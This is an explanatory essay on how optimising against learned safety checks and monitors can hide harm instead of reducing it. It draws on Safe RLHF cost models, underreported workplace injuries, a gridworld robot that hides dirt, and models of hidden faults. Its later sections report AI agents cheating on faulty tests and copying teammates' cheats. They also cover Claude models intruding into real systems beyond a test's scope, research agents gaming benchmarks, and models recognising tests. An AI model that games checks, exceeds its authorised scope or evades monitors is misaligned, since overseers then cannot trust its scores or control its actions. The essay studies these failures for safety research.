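| Unsafe candidate outscored every safe one | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

A larger pool is more likely to contain a safe candidate, which lowers the risk, but it also gives unsafe candidates more chances to rank first, which raises it. As the pool grew, the risk rose with Beaver, where unsafe responses were more likely than safe ones to have very high scores, and fell with Skywork, where the opposite was true. Only the ranking changed between the two runs, so it must account for the difference.

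Beaver's training suggests a reason. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained it to predict which of two answers people would find more helpful, and told those people to judge harmlessness separately. In one example, a complete answer to a harmful question ranks above a refusal for helpfulness and below it for harmlessness. Beaver should therefore score some harmful answers highly. Its designers relied on a separate cost model to penalise those answers. This explanation is plausible, but comparing two reward models can't confirm it.

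Replacing the filter with Google's ShieldGemma gave a similar but weaker pattern. With Beaver as the reward model, the unsafe rate rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, a small increase given standard errors of about 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points. When the accepted candidates included both safe and unsafe responses, an unsafe one ranked first 35% of the time.

These increases are far smaller than those in the toy problem. They also don't show what would happen with thousands of candidates, because the tail condition concerns scores too rare to appear among 256 responses. For the same reason, Skywork's rate might not keep falling with more candidates.

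### Limiting concentration

Wachi and colleagues propose to limit amplification by choosing less aggressively. Their method, constrained pessimistic sampling, picks at random among the accepted candidates but gives more weight to those with higher predicted rewards. It first clips the rewards to a fixed range, so that one enormous score can't dominate. A parameter β controls how cautious the method is. No candidate can become more than

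1 + (range of clipped rewards) / β

times as likely as it would be if every accepted candidate had an equal chance.

In the toy problem, the range is 4 and β is 1, so the limit is a factor of five. Unsafe outputs make up 2.5% of accepted ones, so the method can return them at most 12.5% of the time, however large N is. The observed rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%. With β = 0.02, the limit is a factor of 201, which guarantees nothing here because 201 times 2.5% is more than 100%. The unsafe rate reached 15% at N = 8,192.

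The researchers also prove a more general result. Let κ be the unsafe share of accepted outputs, and let D be the χ² divergence between the system's choices and a random draw from the accepted outputs. This is the same measure of changed behaviour that appears in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. For any method of selection,

|unsafe rate − κ| ≤ √(D κ(1 − κ)).

If D is 0, the unsafe rate is exactly κ. Limiting D therefore limits amplification but doesn't remove the contamination. Lowering κ requires a better filter or a safer language model.

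The method may also do worse than taking the highest-scoring candidate. With Skywork at N = 256, it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the highest-scoring candidate. Skywork tended to rank safe responses first, so following its ranking less closely lost some of that benefit. A designer who doesn't know whether a reward model's errors favor safe or unsafe responses may still accept this loss in exchange for a limit that holds for every N.

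The analysis assumes that the system draws its candidates independently and filters them once. An agent that revises its plan after each score could steer towards the filter's mistakes instead of finding them by chance. Wachi and colleagues expect that this could cause more amplification, but they haven't measured it.

### Learned cost models in training

During training, the learned safety check influences the language model itself. Dai and colleagues describe Safe RLHF as the first method to combine a cost budget with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train language models on people's preferences. Crowdworkers compared pairs of answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. They also labelled each answer safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. One model learned to predict helpfulness, which served as the reward. Another learned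 a cost meant to be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. A Lagrange multiplier balanced the reward against the cost during training.

The researchers first required every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a limit on each answer, so they constrained the average cost instead. Since harmless answers have negative costs, they can offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 10 have an average cost of −2.6.

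Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45% after three rounds of training. Because people judged the answers, this is good evidence that training reduced harm as well as the cost model's score. It is less informative about a cost model that stays fixed, because Dai and colleagues collected new answers and trained a new cost model in every round, so each cost model was used for only one round of optimisation. From the second round, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data.

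The cost model's accuracy at telling safe answers from unsafe ones was 95.6% in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. The prompts and answers also changed between rounds, so the fall doesn't show that the language model had learned to exploit the cost model. The labels were also uncertain, since crowdworkers agreed with each other about safety only 66.5% of the time.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) identifies another source of error. The Safe RLHF cost model learns partly from comparisons, so when both answers in a pair are harmless, training still raises the cost of the less safe one. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels. In the paper's worked example, the comparisons outweigh the labels, and a harmless answer ends up with a positive cost. Pandit and colleagues train their own cost model on safety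 labels alone.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply the Safe RLHF constraint without retraining the language model. Their system generates 20 candidates and returns the one with the highest value of

r − λc,

where r is the predicted reward and c the learned cost. They choose λ in advance, using 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each, so that the average cost meets the budget. With a small Llama model and a budget of −4, λ was about 0.6 and the average cost came to −4.13. Tightening the budget to −4.5 raised λ to 17.4, and a budget of −5 was impossible to meet.

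When the system ranks candidates by r − λc, a lower estimated cost always raises a candidate's score, so selection directly favours candidates whose cost the model has underestimated. With a filter, a lower estimated cost makes no difference once a candidate has passed.

The method's guarantee applies only to the average score from the cost model. To check actual harm, Chittepu and colleagues used two other evaluators. A separate cost model, released by the Safe RLHF team, rated the responses as highly harmful when λ was 0 and much less harmful at the calibrated λ. But when GPT-4o-mini rated the same methods, changing λ made little difference to this method's scores. They argue that GPT-4o-mini tends to rate helpfulness and harmlessness as a single quality. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models.

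That may be part of the reason, but GPT-4o-mini gave another method in the same study better harmlessness ratings as λ increased, so it could detect at least some differences. The specialised cost model is not a fully independent check either, because it was trained on data from the same labelling scheme as Chittepu and colleagues' cost model, so the two may share mistakes. The experiment shows that the method controls the learned cost, but not how much of the reduction in cost reflected less harm.

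*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a high-probability guarantee that the average learned cost will stay within its limit. Like Wendl and colleagues' guarantee, it covers only the measured cost.

### Whether training exploits the cost model

Researchers have measured this kind of exploitation in reward models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates a law that Gao and colleagues published in 2023. Under this law, if K is the limit on how far training may move a model from its starting point, true reward at first grows in proportion to √K, then declines once K passes some value K*.

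A cost budget might produce a different curve, because the pressure to reduce cost eases once the average is within budget. The pressure for reward continues, and it favours rewarding answers that the cost model scores too low. None of the cost-model studies described above measures true harm as optimisation against a fixed cost model becomes stronger, so they can't show whether a similar turning point exists.

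Pandit and colleagues had human experts review two language models' answers to 1,000 prompts. The new cost model accepted 786 answers from the model trained with Safe RLHF, of which the experts judged 72 (9.2%) unsafe. It accepted 898 answers from the model trained against the new cost model, of which the experts judged 56 (6.2%) unsafe. If training had mainly exploited the cost model's mistakes, the second percentage would probably have been higher. But the two language models also differed in how they were trained, and a single check at the end can't show whether harm had begun to rise again.

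Most direct measurements come from safety models used as rewards rather than as costs under a budget. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model that was rewarded only by a safety classifier and achieved near-perfect safety scores by refusing a very large share of requests. When the reward also penalised excessive refusal, the safety score from WildGuard, a different classifier, rose from about 60 to over 97.

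In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two language models using a reward from Jev, a commercial safety model that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. Before this training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful (11.2%). To track its mistakes during training, Lee and colleagues used other safety models to look for harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed.

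They distinguish between the share of harmful answers that Jev passes and the number it passes. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers per 1,000 prompts and Jev passes 11 of them. After training, the model gives 10, and Jev passes 5. The share has risen from 11% to 50%, but the number has fallen from 11 to 5. Training has reduced the harmful answers that Jev detects faster than those it misses, but the model is still safer because it gives fewer of both.

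When the reward was Jev's probability that an answer was harmless, the amount of harm that Jev missed fell in all 11 runs, according to the main reference model. These included some runs with weaker or stronger optimisation. The fall was statistically significant in seven runs. However, the share of harm that Jev missed rose in most runs.

The outcome was worse when the researchers converted Jev's estimate into a yes-or-no reward, with missed harm increasing significantly in both runs. One possible reason is that the yes-or-no reward gives the same score to a harmful answer that Jev rates as 5% likely to be harmful and a refusal rated at 0.1%, whereas the probability reward still slightly favours the refusal. With WildGuard as the reward, missed harm as measured by a second reference model increased significantly in one of two runs.

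These results show that training can, but doesn't always, increase the harm that a learned safety model misses. They may also understate the problem, because safety models tend to make the same mistakes. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had missed, when about 3 would be expected if their errors were independent. Lee and colleagues also had people label 200 answers from the last 50 steps of training. Of the 10 answers that the labelers judged harmful but Jev had confidently passed, each of the other language models used as judges caught at most one. Since all 200 answers came from the end of training, they can't show whether such misses had become more common.

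## Lowering the record instead of the danger

Training against a safety model favours harmful answers that the safety model misses. When an agent's actions affect what is recorded, a penalty can also reward the agent for keeping events out of the record, which lowers the measured cost even though the events still happen.

### Preventing an injury or avoiding the record

Suppose a machine in a factory injures one worker a year, and head office charges the supervisor λ for each recorded injury. The supervisor can repair the machine, which costs e = 10 and prevents the injury, or try to keep the injury off the record, which costs k = 2. An injury normally has a 90% chance of being recorded, but a 10% chance if the supervisor tries to hide it. These figures are invented.

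| Choice | Injuries per year | Expected loss | λ = 2 | λ = 20 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0.9λ | 1.8 | 18 | 90 |
| Avoid the record | 1 | 2 + 0.1λ | 2.2 | 4 | 12 |
| Repair the machine | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With a penalty of 2, the supervisor loses least by doing nothing. With a penalty of 20, the supervisor loses least by keeping injuries off the record. Recorded injuries then fall from 0.9 to 0.1 a year, but the machine still injures one worker a year. Repairing the machine becomes the supervisor's best choice only when the penalty is much larger.

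In general, let p be the normal chance that an injury enters the record, and q the chance when someone tries to keep it out. Avoiding the record costs less than doing nothing when λ > k/(p − q), which is 2.5 here. It costs less than prevention when

k + qλ < e.

If attempts to avoid the record always succeed, q is 0 and the condition is k < e. No penalty will then lead to a repair. If the attempts sometimes fail, prevention becomes the better option for the agent once λ exceeds (e − k)/q, which is 80 in the example.

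A Lagrange multiplier may never reach that level, because it stops rising once the recorded cost is within budget. With a budget of 0.5 recorded injuries a year, λ would settle at 2.5, since at that penalty the supervisor could meet the budget by keeping some injuries out of the record. Only a budget below 0.1 would push λ up to 80.

The comparison leaves out the supervisor's conscience, the law and the injured worker's need for treatment. All three make it harder to keep an injury off the record, so k may often be larger than e.

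### Injuries missing from US records

An injury counts towards a US employer's recordable injury rate only if the worker tells the employer and the employer enters it in a log. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then collects log entries from a sample of employers in an annual survey. Injuries can go uncounted at each stage.

Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 US studies of whether workers reported injuries and illnesses to managers or claimed compensation for them. The lowest rate of underreporting was 20%, for apprentice carpenters who had not reported their injuries to management. The highest was 91%, for nursing home workers with low back pain who had not filed a compensation claim. The range is wide partly because the studies asked about different things. Thirteen of the studies used convenience samples,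 so their figures may not represent workers in general.

Workers with more severe injuries filed claims much more often. In a Michigan study of workers with diagnosed repetitive strain, 74% filed no claim, but the figure was only 25% among those who missed more than seven days of work in a row. Workers' reasons for not reporting included fear, the time it took, and a belief that the injury was minor or part of the job. For someone who finds reporting slow or frightening, k is below zero because staying silent is easier than reporting. Injuries can therefore go unrecorded even where nobody earns a bonus for a low injury rate.

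Employers also leave out injuries they know about. Wuellner, Adams and Bonauto (*Establishment Characteristics in Injury Underreporting*, 2016) matched nine years of compensation claims in Washington State to employers' answers to the federal survey. Employers had reported about 70% of the claims that belonged in the survey. The true gap may be larger, since some injuries appear in neither system. Gunter (*An update on SOII undercount research activities*, 2016) adds that employers were more likely to report fractures and bruises than sprains and strains.

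If employers always recorded 70% of injuries, the recorded rate would still rise and fall with the true one. But in Washington, under-reporting increased slightly over the period. If an employer goes from recording 75% of injuries to recording 65%, its recorded injury rate will fall by 13% even if its workers are no safer.

An injury may be missing from the records because of a mistake rather than deliberate suppression. Washington researchers asked 103 workplaces about 171 compensation claims that seemed to be missing from the survey. According to Gunter, the employer's injury log was wrong in 45% of cases, and the employer had made a mistake on the survey in another 15%. The employers mostly blamed misunderstood rules, lost information and clerical errors. But an employer who had deliberately left out an injury would have had good reason to call it an oversight.

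A separate set of interviews gives some evidence that incentives matter. Wuellner and Bonauto (2014), in *Employer Recordkeeping and Injury Reporting*, compared Washington workplaces that had reported all their eligible claims with those that had not. The workplaces with unreported claims were more likely to use injury data to judge the performance of supervisors and of the people who kept the injury records. The payoff comparison predicts this, but the study covered only 110 workplaces and can't show that the practice caused the omissions. About 90% broke the record-keeping rules in some way, and compliance was similarly poor in both groups.

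### Reclassified injuries

An injury can also stay in the records but move to a category that managers watch less closely. US employers record injuries that cause missed days of work separately from those that lead to restricted duties. Many companies judge themselves by the lost-time rate, which is based on the first category.

Welch, Dong and colleagues found that lost-time rates at the largest US construction employers fell by as much as 92% between 1988 and 1999. Over roughly the same period, lost-time cases across the construction industry fell by 45%, from 3.3 to 1.8 per 100 full-time workers, while restricted-duty cases rose from 0.7 to 1.2. The combined rate therefore fell by only 25%, from 4.0 to 3.0. Moving cases to restricted duty could account for at most a third of the fall in lost-time cases.

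Giving an injured worker lighter work instead of time off lowers the lost-time rate but not the recordable injury rate, which includes both kinds of case. It may also be good practice, if the worker can safely do the lighter work. Reclassifying the worker as an independent contractor has a larger effect, because the employer doesn't have to record a contractor's injuries. Welch and colleagues report that at least 14% of construction employers in Massachusetts misclassified workers as independent contractors.

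Some reclassification is accidental. In interviews across four states, employers usually knew that they had to record a hypothetical injury, but many did not classify it as a lost-time case. In the follow-up of 171 claims, 35% of the apparent omissions arose because the compensation system and the survey treated the case differently. These cases differ from suppressed reports because the employer may have recorded them correctly.

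### Whether incentives suppress reports

BP based its incentive programmes on measures of personal safety, and many other US employers have rewarded low injury rates. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a US Government Accountability Office report, used a 2010 survey to estimate that 22% of manufacturers had programmes that rewarded low rates of reported injury and about 14% had programmes that rewarded safe behaviour, such as suggesting improvements.

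Several of the more than 50 experts and officials GAO interviewed thought that rewards for low injury rates discouraged reporting. They expected the problem to be worst when injuries were easy to hide, rewards were large, or a whole team lost its reward because of one member's injury.

The research was much more limited. Of the 26 studies that the investigators reviewed, six evaluated incentive programmes and only two examined reporting. Both found no effect, but one studied only rewards for behaviour. The other asked nurses how often people at their workplaces reported injuries, which may differ from how often they did. Three of the remaining studies found that incentives reduced injury rates, but they did not measure reporting, so the reduction could have come from fewer injuries or fewer reports.

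Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013), in *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, surveyed 1,020 apprentices anonymously. Reporting was 50% less common where employers disciplined workers for being injured, according to Safety+Health's *Fear of discipline may discourage injury reporting*, but the survey found no link between reporting and rewards for avoiding injury. Kyung and colleagues' summary of the same survey lists such rewards among the factors associated with more reporting. The evidence that punishment discourages reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that rewards do, though both rest on workers' own accounts. Punishment may matter more because a worker who fears dismissal has more to lose than one who might miss a small prize.

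The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, has acted against bonuses for low injury rates. Its cooperative programmes exempt companies with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections, and one of these programmes already excluded companies that paid such bonuses. After the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended a consistent policy, OSHA extended the exclusion to a programme for small employers in September 2013. GAO records that OSHA added a description of safety incentives and disincentives to its inspectors' manual in October 2015.

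After these changes, workers at a workplace in the larger programme could no longer earn a bonus for a low recorded injury rate, but the company could still earn an exemption from inspections. To stay in the programme, the workplace had to keep its injury rate below its industry's average in at least one of the last three years.

### A robot that hides dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* demonstrates the same problem in a trained agent. A simulated robot moves around a 25-cell grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one load at a time, or cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, up to 24, and training rewards the robot for raising this count. The true reward is the number of loads that reach the bin.

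The sensor can barely distinguish cleaning from covering. Across 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that covered all the dirt scored 24.0 on average, and one that delivered it to the bin scored 23.9. Their true rewards were 0 and 3.6.

A robot trained for 500 episodes on the sensor's count finished with a score of 23 and a true reward of 0. It had covered two patches of dirt and delivered nothing. The researcher then trained another robot with a cost of 1 each time it covered dirt, plus 1 if it ended the episode still carrying a load. This robot also scored 23, but it covered nothing and had a true reward of 2 out of 4.

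The cost worked because it matched the gap between the sensor and the truth. In this grid, dirt that has disappeared from the sensor's view must be in the bin, under a rug or still inside the robot. Therefore

rise in the sensor's count = true reward + cost.

If the designer caps the cost at K, the true reward in every episode is at least the rise in the count minus K. The repaired robot still had a flaw. Its count rose by 3, its true reward was 2 and its cost was 1. It had covered nothing, so by the equation it must have ended the episode carrying a load, although the paper says it no longer did this.

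The designer could write this cost only because she already knew both ways of raising the count without cleaning. A third way would raise the count without adding to the cost, so the equation would no longer hold.

The cost may not explain the whole improvement. The repaired robot trained for 800 episodes, and demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, ordinary experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true reward fell back towards the first robot's. The comparison also involved only one robot of each kind on a single layout.

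### Removing the payoff and rewarding honest reports

In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that penalising the faults a monitor detects can favour faults it misses. The model includes tasks that an agent cannot complete honestly, where the temptation to cheat is greatest because honest work earns nothing.

A larger fine does not reliably solve the problem. In Hochberg's main example, the monitor catches 10% of hidden faults, and a fine deters them on impossible tasks only if it is more than 8.7 times the reward for success. If the monitor also wrongly flags 5% of honest behaviour, the fine has to be twice as large, because honest agents are sometimes fined too. If it flags honest behaviour as often as hidden faults, no fine is large enough.

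Published training runs offer some evidence in favour of penalties. Hochberg reanalysed runs in which language models earned reward for code that passed a visible test. Some runs also penalised the models when a probe of their internal activity suggested deception. In 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, the share of solutions that passed the visible test exceeded the share that passed all tests by more than 30 percentage points. With the largest penalty, the gap was that wide in only 13 of 90 runs. Nobody has yet tested whether the model's conditions apply to language-model training more broadly.

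Hochberg compares two alternatives to relying on a penalty alone. One is to repair the task or test that rewards the fault, so that the fault takes effort and earns nothing, whether or not the monitor catches it. In the cleaning grid, the designer could reward loads delivered to the bin instead of clean-looking cells. In the model, attempts at the fault decline slowly if they take little effort. Developers also tend to repair only the flaws that their monitors reveal, so this remedy has some of the same limits as the cleaning robot's safety cost.

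The other is to keep the penalty but pay the agent for honestly reporting that a task cannot be done. The payment has to exceed what a hidden fault earns, which is 0.87 in the example, when completing a task earns 1. An agent could then collect the payment by calling a difficult but solvable task impossible, so the developer checks some of the reports and pays nothing for false ones. If r is the payment, σ the share of reports checked and w the agent's estimate of the chance that the task is impossible, a report is worth

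r[1 − σ(1 − w)].

The table gives the expected payoffs when r = 1 and the developer checks 20% of reports. Honest work on a solvable task subtracts 0.05 from the agent's payoff.

| Agent's estimate that the task is impossible | Honest work | Hidden fault | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The agent does best by working when it is confident of success and by reporting when it has serious doubts. In between, it still does best by committing the fault. Checking fewer reports would close this gap by making reporting more attractive, but checking too few would encourage the agent to report tasks it could have solved. In this example, the right share of reports to check is about 14%. A developer can't calculate that share from the monitor's records, because it depends on how many faults the monitor misses.

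The timing of the reward can matter as well. When Hochberg simulated a single neural network that handled every kind of task and added the reward and the penalty at the same time, honest reports often failed to replace hidden faults by the end of training. This happened in about half of the runs with a simple training algorithm and in all of the runs with Adam, a more widely used one. Rewarding reports from the start of training prevented it in nearly all runs. According to Hochberg, OpenAI is now changing the graders that score its models so that they reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

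Some employers use similar remedies. Michaels (2018), in *7 Ways to Improve Operations Without Sacrificing Worker Safety*, writes that the chemical company LyondellBasell gives no manager a bonus after a fire, a chemical release or a serious injury, however low the recordable injury rate. Michaels, who ran OSHA from 2009 to 2017, also argues that companies should make injury reporting an absolute requirement. OSHA has recommended rewarding workers for identifying hazards or helping to investigate near misses, according to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012).

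Rewarding reports can lead workers to file many trivial ones, just as it can lead an agent to report solvable tasks as impossible. The drug company Allergan counts workers' reports of near misses and unsafe conditions, but Michaels notes that it also measures how quickly it deals with the serious hazards they identify.

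## Language-model agents with good safety scores and harmful conduct

At BP's refineries, injury rates improved while a serious hazard remained. The closest equivalent in AI would be a language model that does well on routine safety tests but causes harm in situations the tests leave out. Several findings from 2026 are relevant, but some fit this pattern much better than others.

### Chat tests and work with tools

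Many safety tests give a language model a prompt and grade its answer. A language-model agent can also run code, edit files and send requests over a network, often over many steps. A model might refuse every request for hacking advice in a chat, yet break into a computer because that is the quickest way to finish a task.

The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, in which harmful tendencies appear only in some situations. It acknowledges that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its score is a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere.

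Cybersecurity tests have already led to real intrusions. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the internet connected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

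Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth case, from January 2026, which staff found only while gathering material for an outside reviewer.

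Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million, whereas the UK institute saw unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs. The two rates are compatible because few of the 481 million transcripts gave a model the opportunity to act this way. The first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million of them, or 2%, for signs of internet access. A model can therefore misbehave often in one unusual setting and still have a tiny rate of misbehavior averaged over all its work.

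These incidents fit the industrial pattern only in part. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models, and the task itself was to break into something. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The hazard was not entirely hidden, because the company had described both faults in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. In the four intrusions, a barrier against this known hazard was missing because the testers wrongly believed that the models were offline.

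### Cheating alone and in teams

A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence that a good record in one setting may not carry over to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language-model agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the expected wrong answer.

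Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Code that passed the visible tests automatically received an "accepted" label. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

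In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated with that sentence in their instructions, while only 4 of 68 team members cheated without it.

Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In another, the copying rate was 96%, and it fell only to 68% with an added line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised it.

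Vaid suggests two reasons why agents copy cheats. An accepted cheat may act as permission by showing what the system tolerates. It also gives agents a method that works when every honest attempt has failed. Both reasons probably matter. A working cheat with no author or label raised cheating among lone agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record labelled it accepted than when it was rejected, unlabelled or reversed.

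Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours but no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of other agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent. It rose to only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat. The spread of cheating evidently depends a great deal on the task, and all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test.

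### Rates per agent and rates per group

A test of lone agents measures how often cheating starts, but it doesn't measure how readily cheating spreads. Suppose n agents share a record, and each has a probability p of cheating before it has seen anyone else's work. The chance that at least one of an agent's n − 1 teammates cheats in the first round is

s = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

If every cheat is accepted, an agent cheats in the second round with probability

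sa + (1 − s)b,

where a is the chance of cheating after seeing an accepted cheat and b the chance after seeing only honest work. With Vaid's figures of 7%, 94% and 4% for p, a and b, 22% of agents would cheat in the second round in a team of 4, and 64% in a team of 16. Even if p were only 1%, the figure would be 87% for 256 agents sharing one record.

This illustration is rough because it assumes that agents start cheating independently. In practice, agents are more likely to cheat on some problems than others, so first cheats would be concentrated in fewer teams and the average would be lower. Still, a developer who tested agents one at a time and found a rate of 1% would know little about what a large team might do.

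Individual rates can also put models in the wrong order. Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three OpenAI models:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

gpt-4.1 looks safer than gpt-5.6-terra when no cheat is in view, although with 78 agents in each group the difference could be chance. After one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 is clearly worse. A developer who chose between them by the first column would probably pick the model that is more dangerous in a team.

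For one model, Claude Opus 5.5, good conduct when working alone did predict good conduct with teammates. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Zero cheats in 84 cases is still compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 4%. The advantage may also depend on the setting or the model version. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

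Vaid recommends that safety evaluations let agents see the graded work of other agents. The resulting rate would describe the group as well as its members. A developer would also have to test different team sizes and ways of sharing work, since a fully shared record exposes agents to more cheats than a network where each agent sees the work of only six neighbours.

### Safety scores that did generalise

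Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, found that training against safety tests can improve behaviour beyond those tests. They set AI agents to work as researchers, looking for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour:

- giving way to a user's mistaken belief;
- complying with a disguised harmful request;
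- following instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output;
- seeking power;
- deception;
- making claims that a source doesn't support;
- social bias;
- violating privacy;
- reward hacking;
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them out and received scores on three to five benchmarks. If a model starts with a score of B on a benchmark and reaches S after training, where 1 is perfect, the method has closed this fraction of the gap:

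(S − B) / (1 − B).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and did nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of 0. Using the geometric mean makes it harder for a method to score well by exploiting a flaw in a single benchmark.

Scores improved on all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. In all ten cases, the method that did best on the visible benchmarks scored better than the untrained model on the hidden one. They then ran Petri, an auditing tool that tests a model in simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

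The Petri result is more independent than the results on the hidden benchmarks, because those benchmarks helped determine which of the leading methods went on to the Petri audit. The Petri score also improved as the scores used for optimisation rose. If the agents had mainly been exploiting flaws in the benchmarks, the two sets of scores would probably have diverged as the search continued.

The variety of benchmarks seems to have been essential, since the improvement did not generalise when agents optimised only one. An agent may improve on a single test by learning a narrow trick, such as resisting one way of disguising a harmful request, but resisting three different disguises is harder without a broader change in behaviour.

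A monitor and a follow-up review also identified cheating by the research agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would raise its score, deliberately exploiting the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts and reported none of them as the best method. They caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

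The checks on unmeasured behaviour were limited. In the main experiments, each search targeted one of ten failures and rejected methods that damaged mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following, but not methods that worsened any of the other nine failures. Chen and colleagues note that such trade-offs can occur, and in later runs they had agents work on all ten failures together. They did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further reinforcement learning. The agents had no score to improve for failures without a benchmark, and the researchers suggest that some failures may appear only during days of work with tools.

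In one later run, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so the result is weaker evidence about whether the improvement would generalise.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, that much alignment work is hard to supervise, so automated researchers could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing failures that public tests already measure, so their success may not extend to failures that nobody can yet measure.

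### A low risk rating based on limited capabilities

A developer can also conclude that a model is low-risk because it isn't yet capable of doing much damage. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on safeguards and alignment training.

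METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while the company reviewed it.

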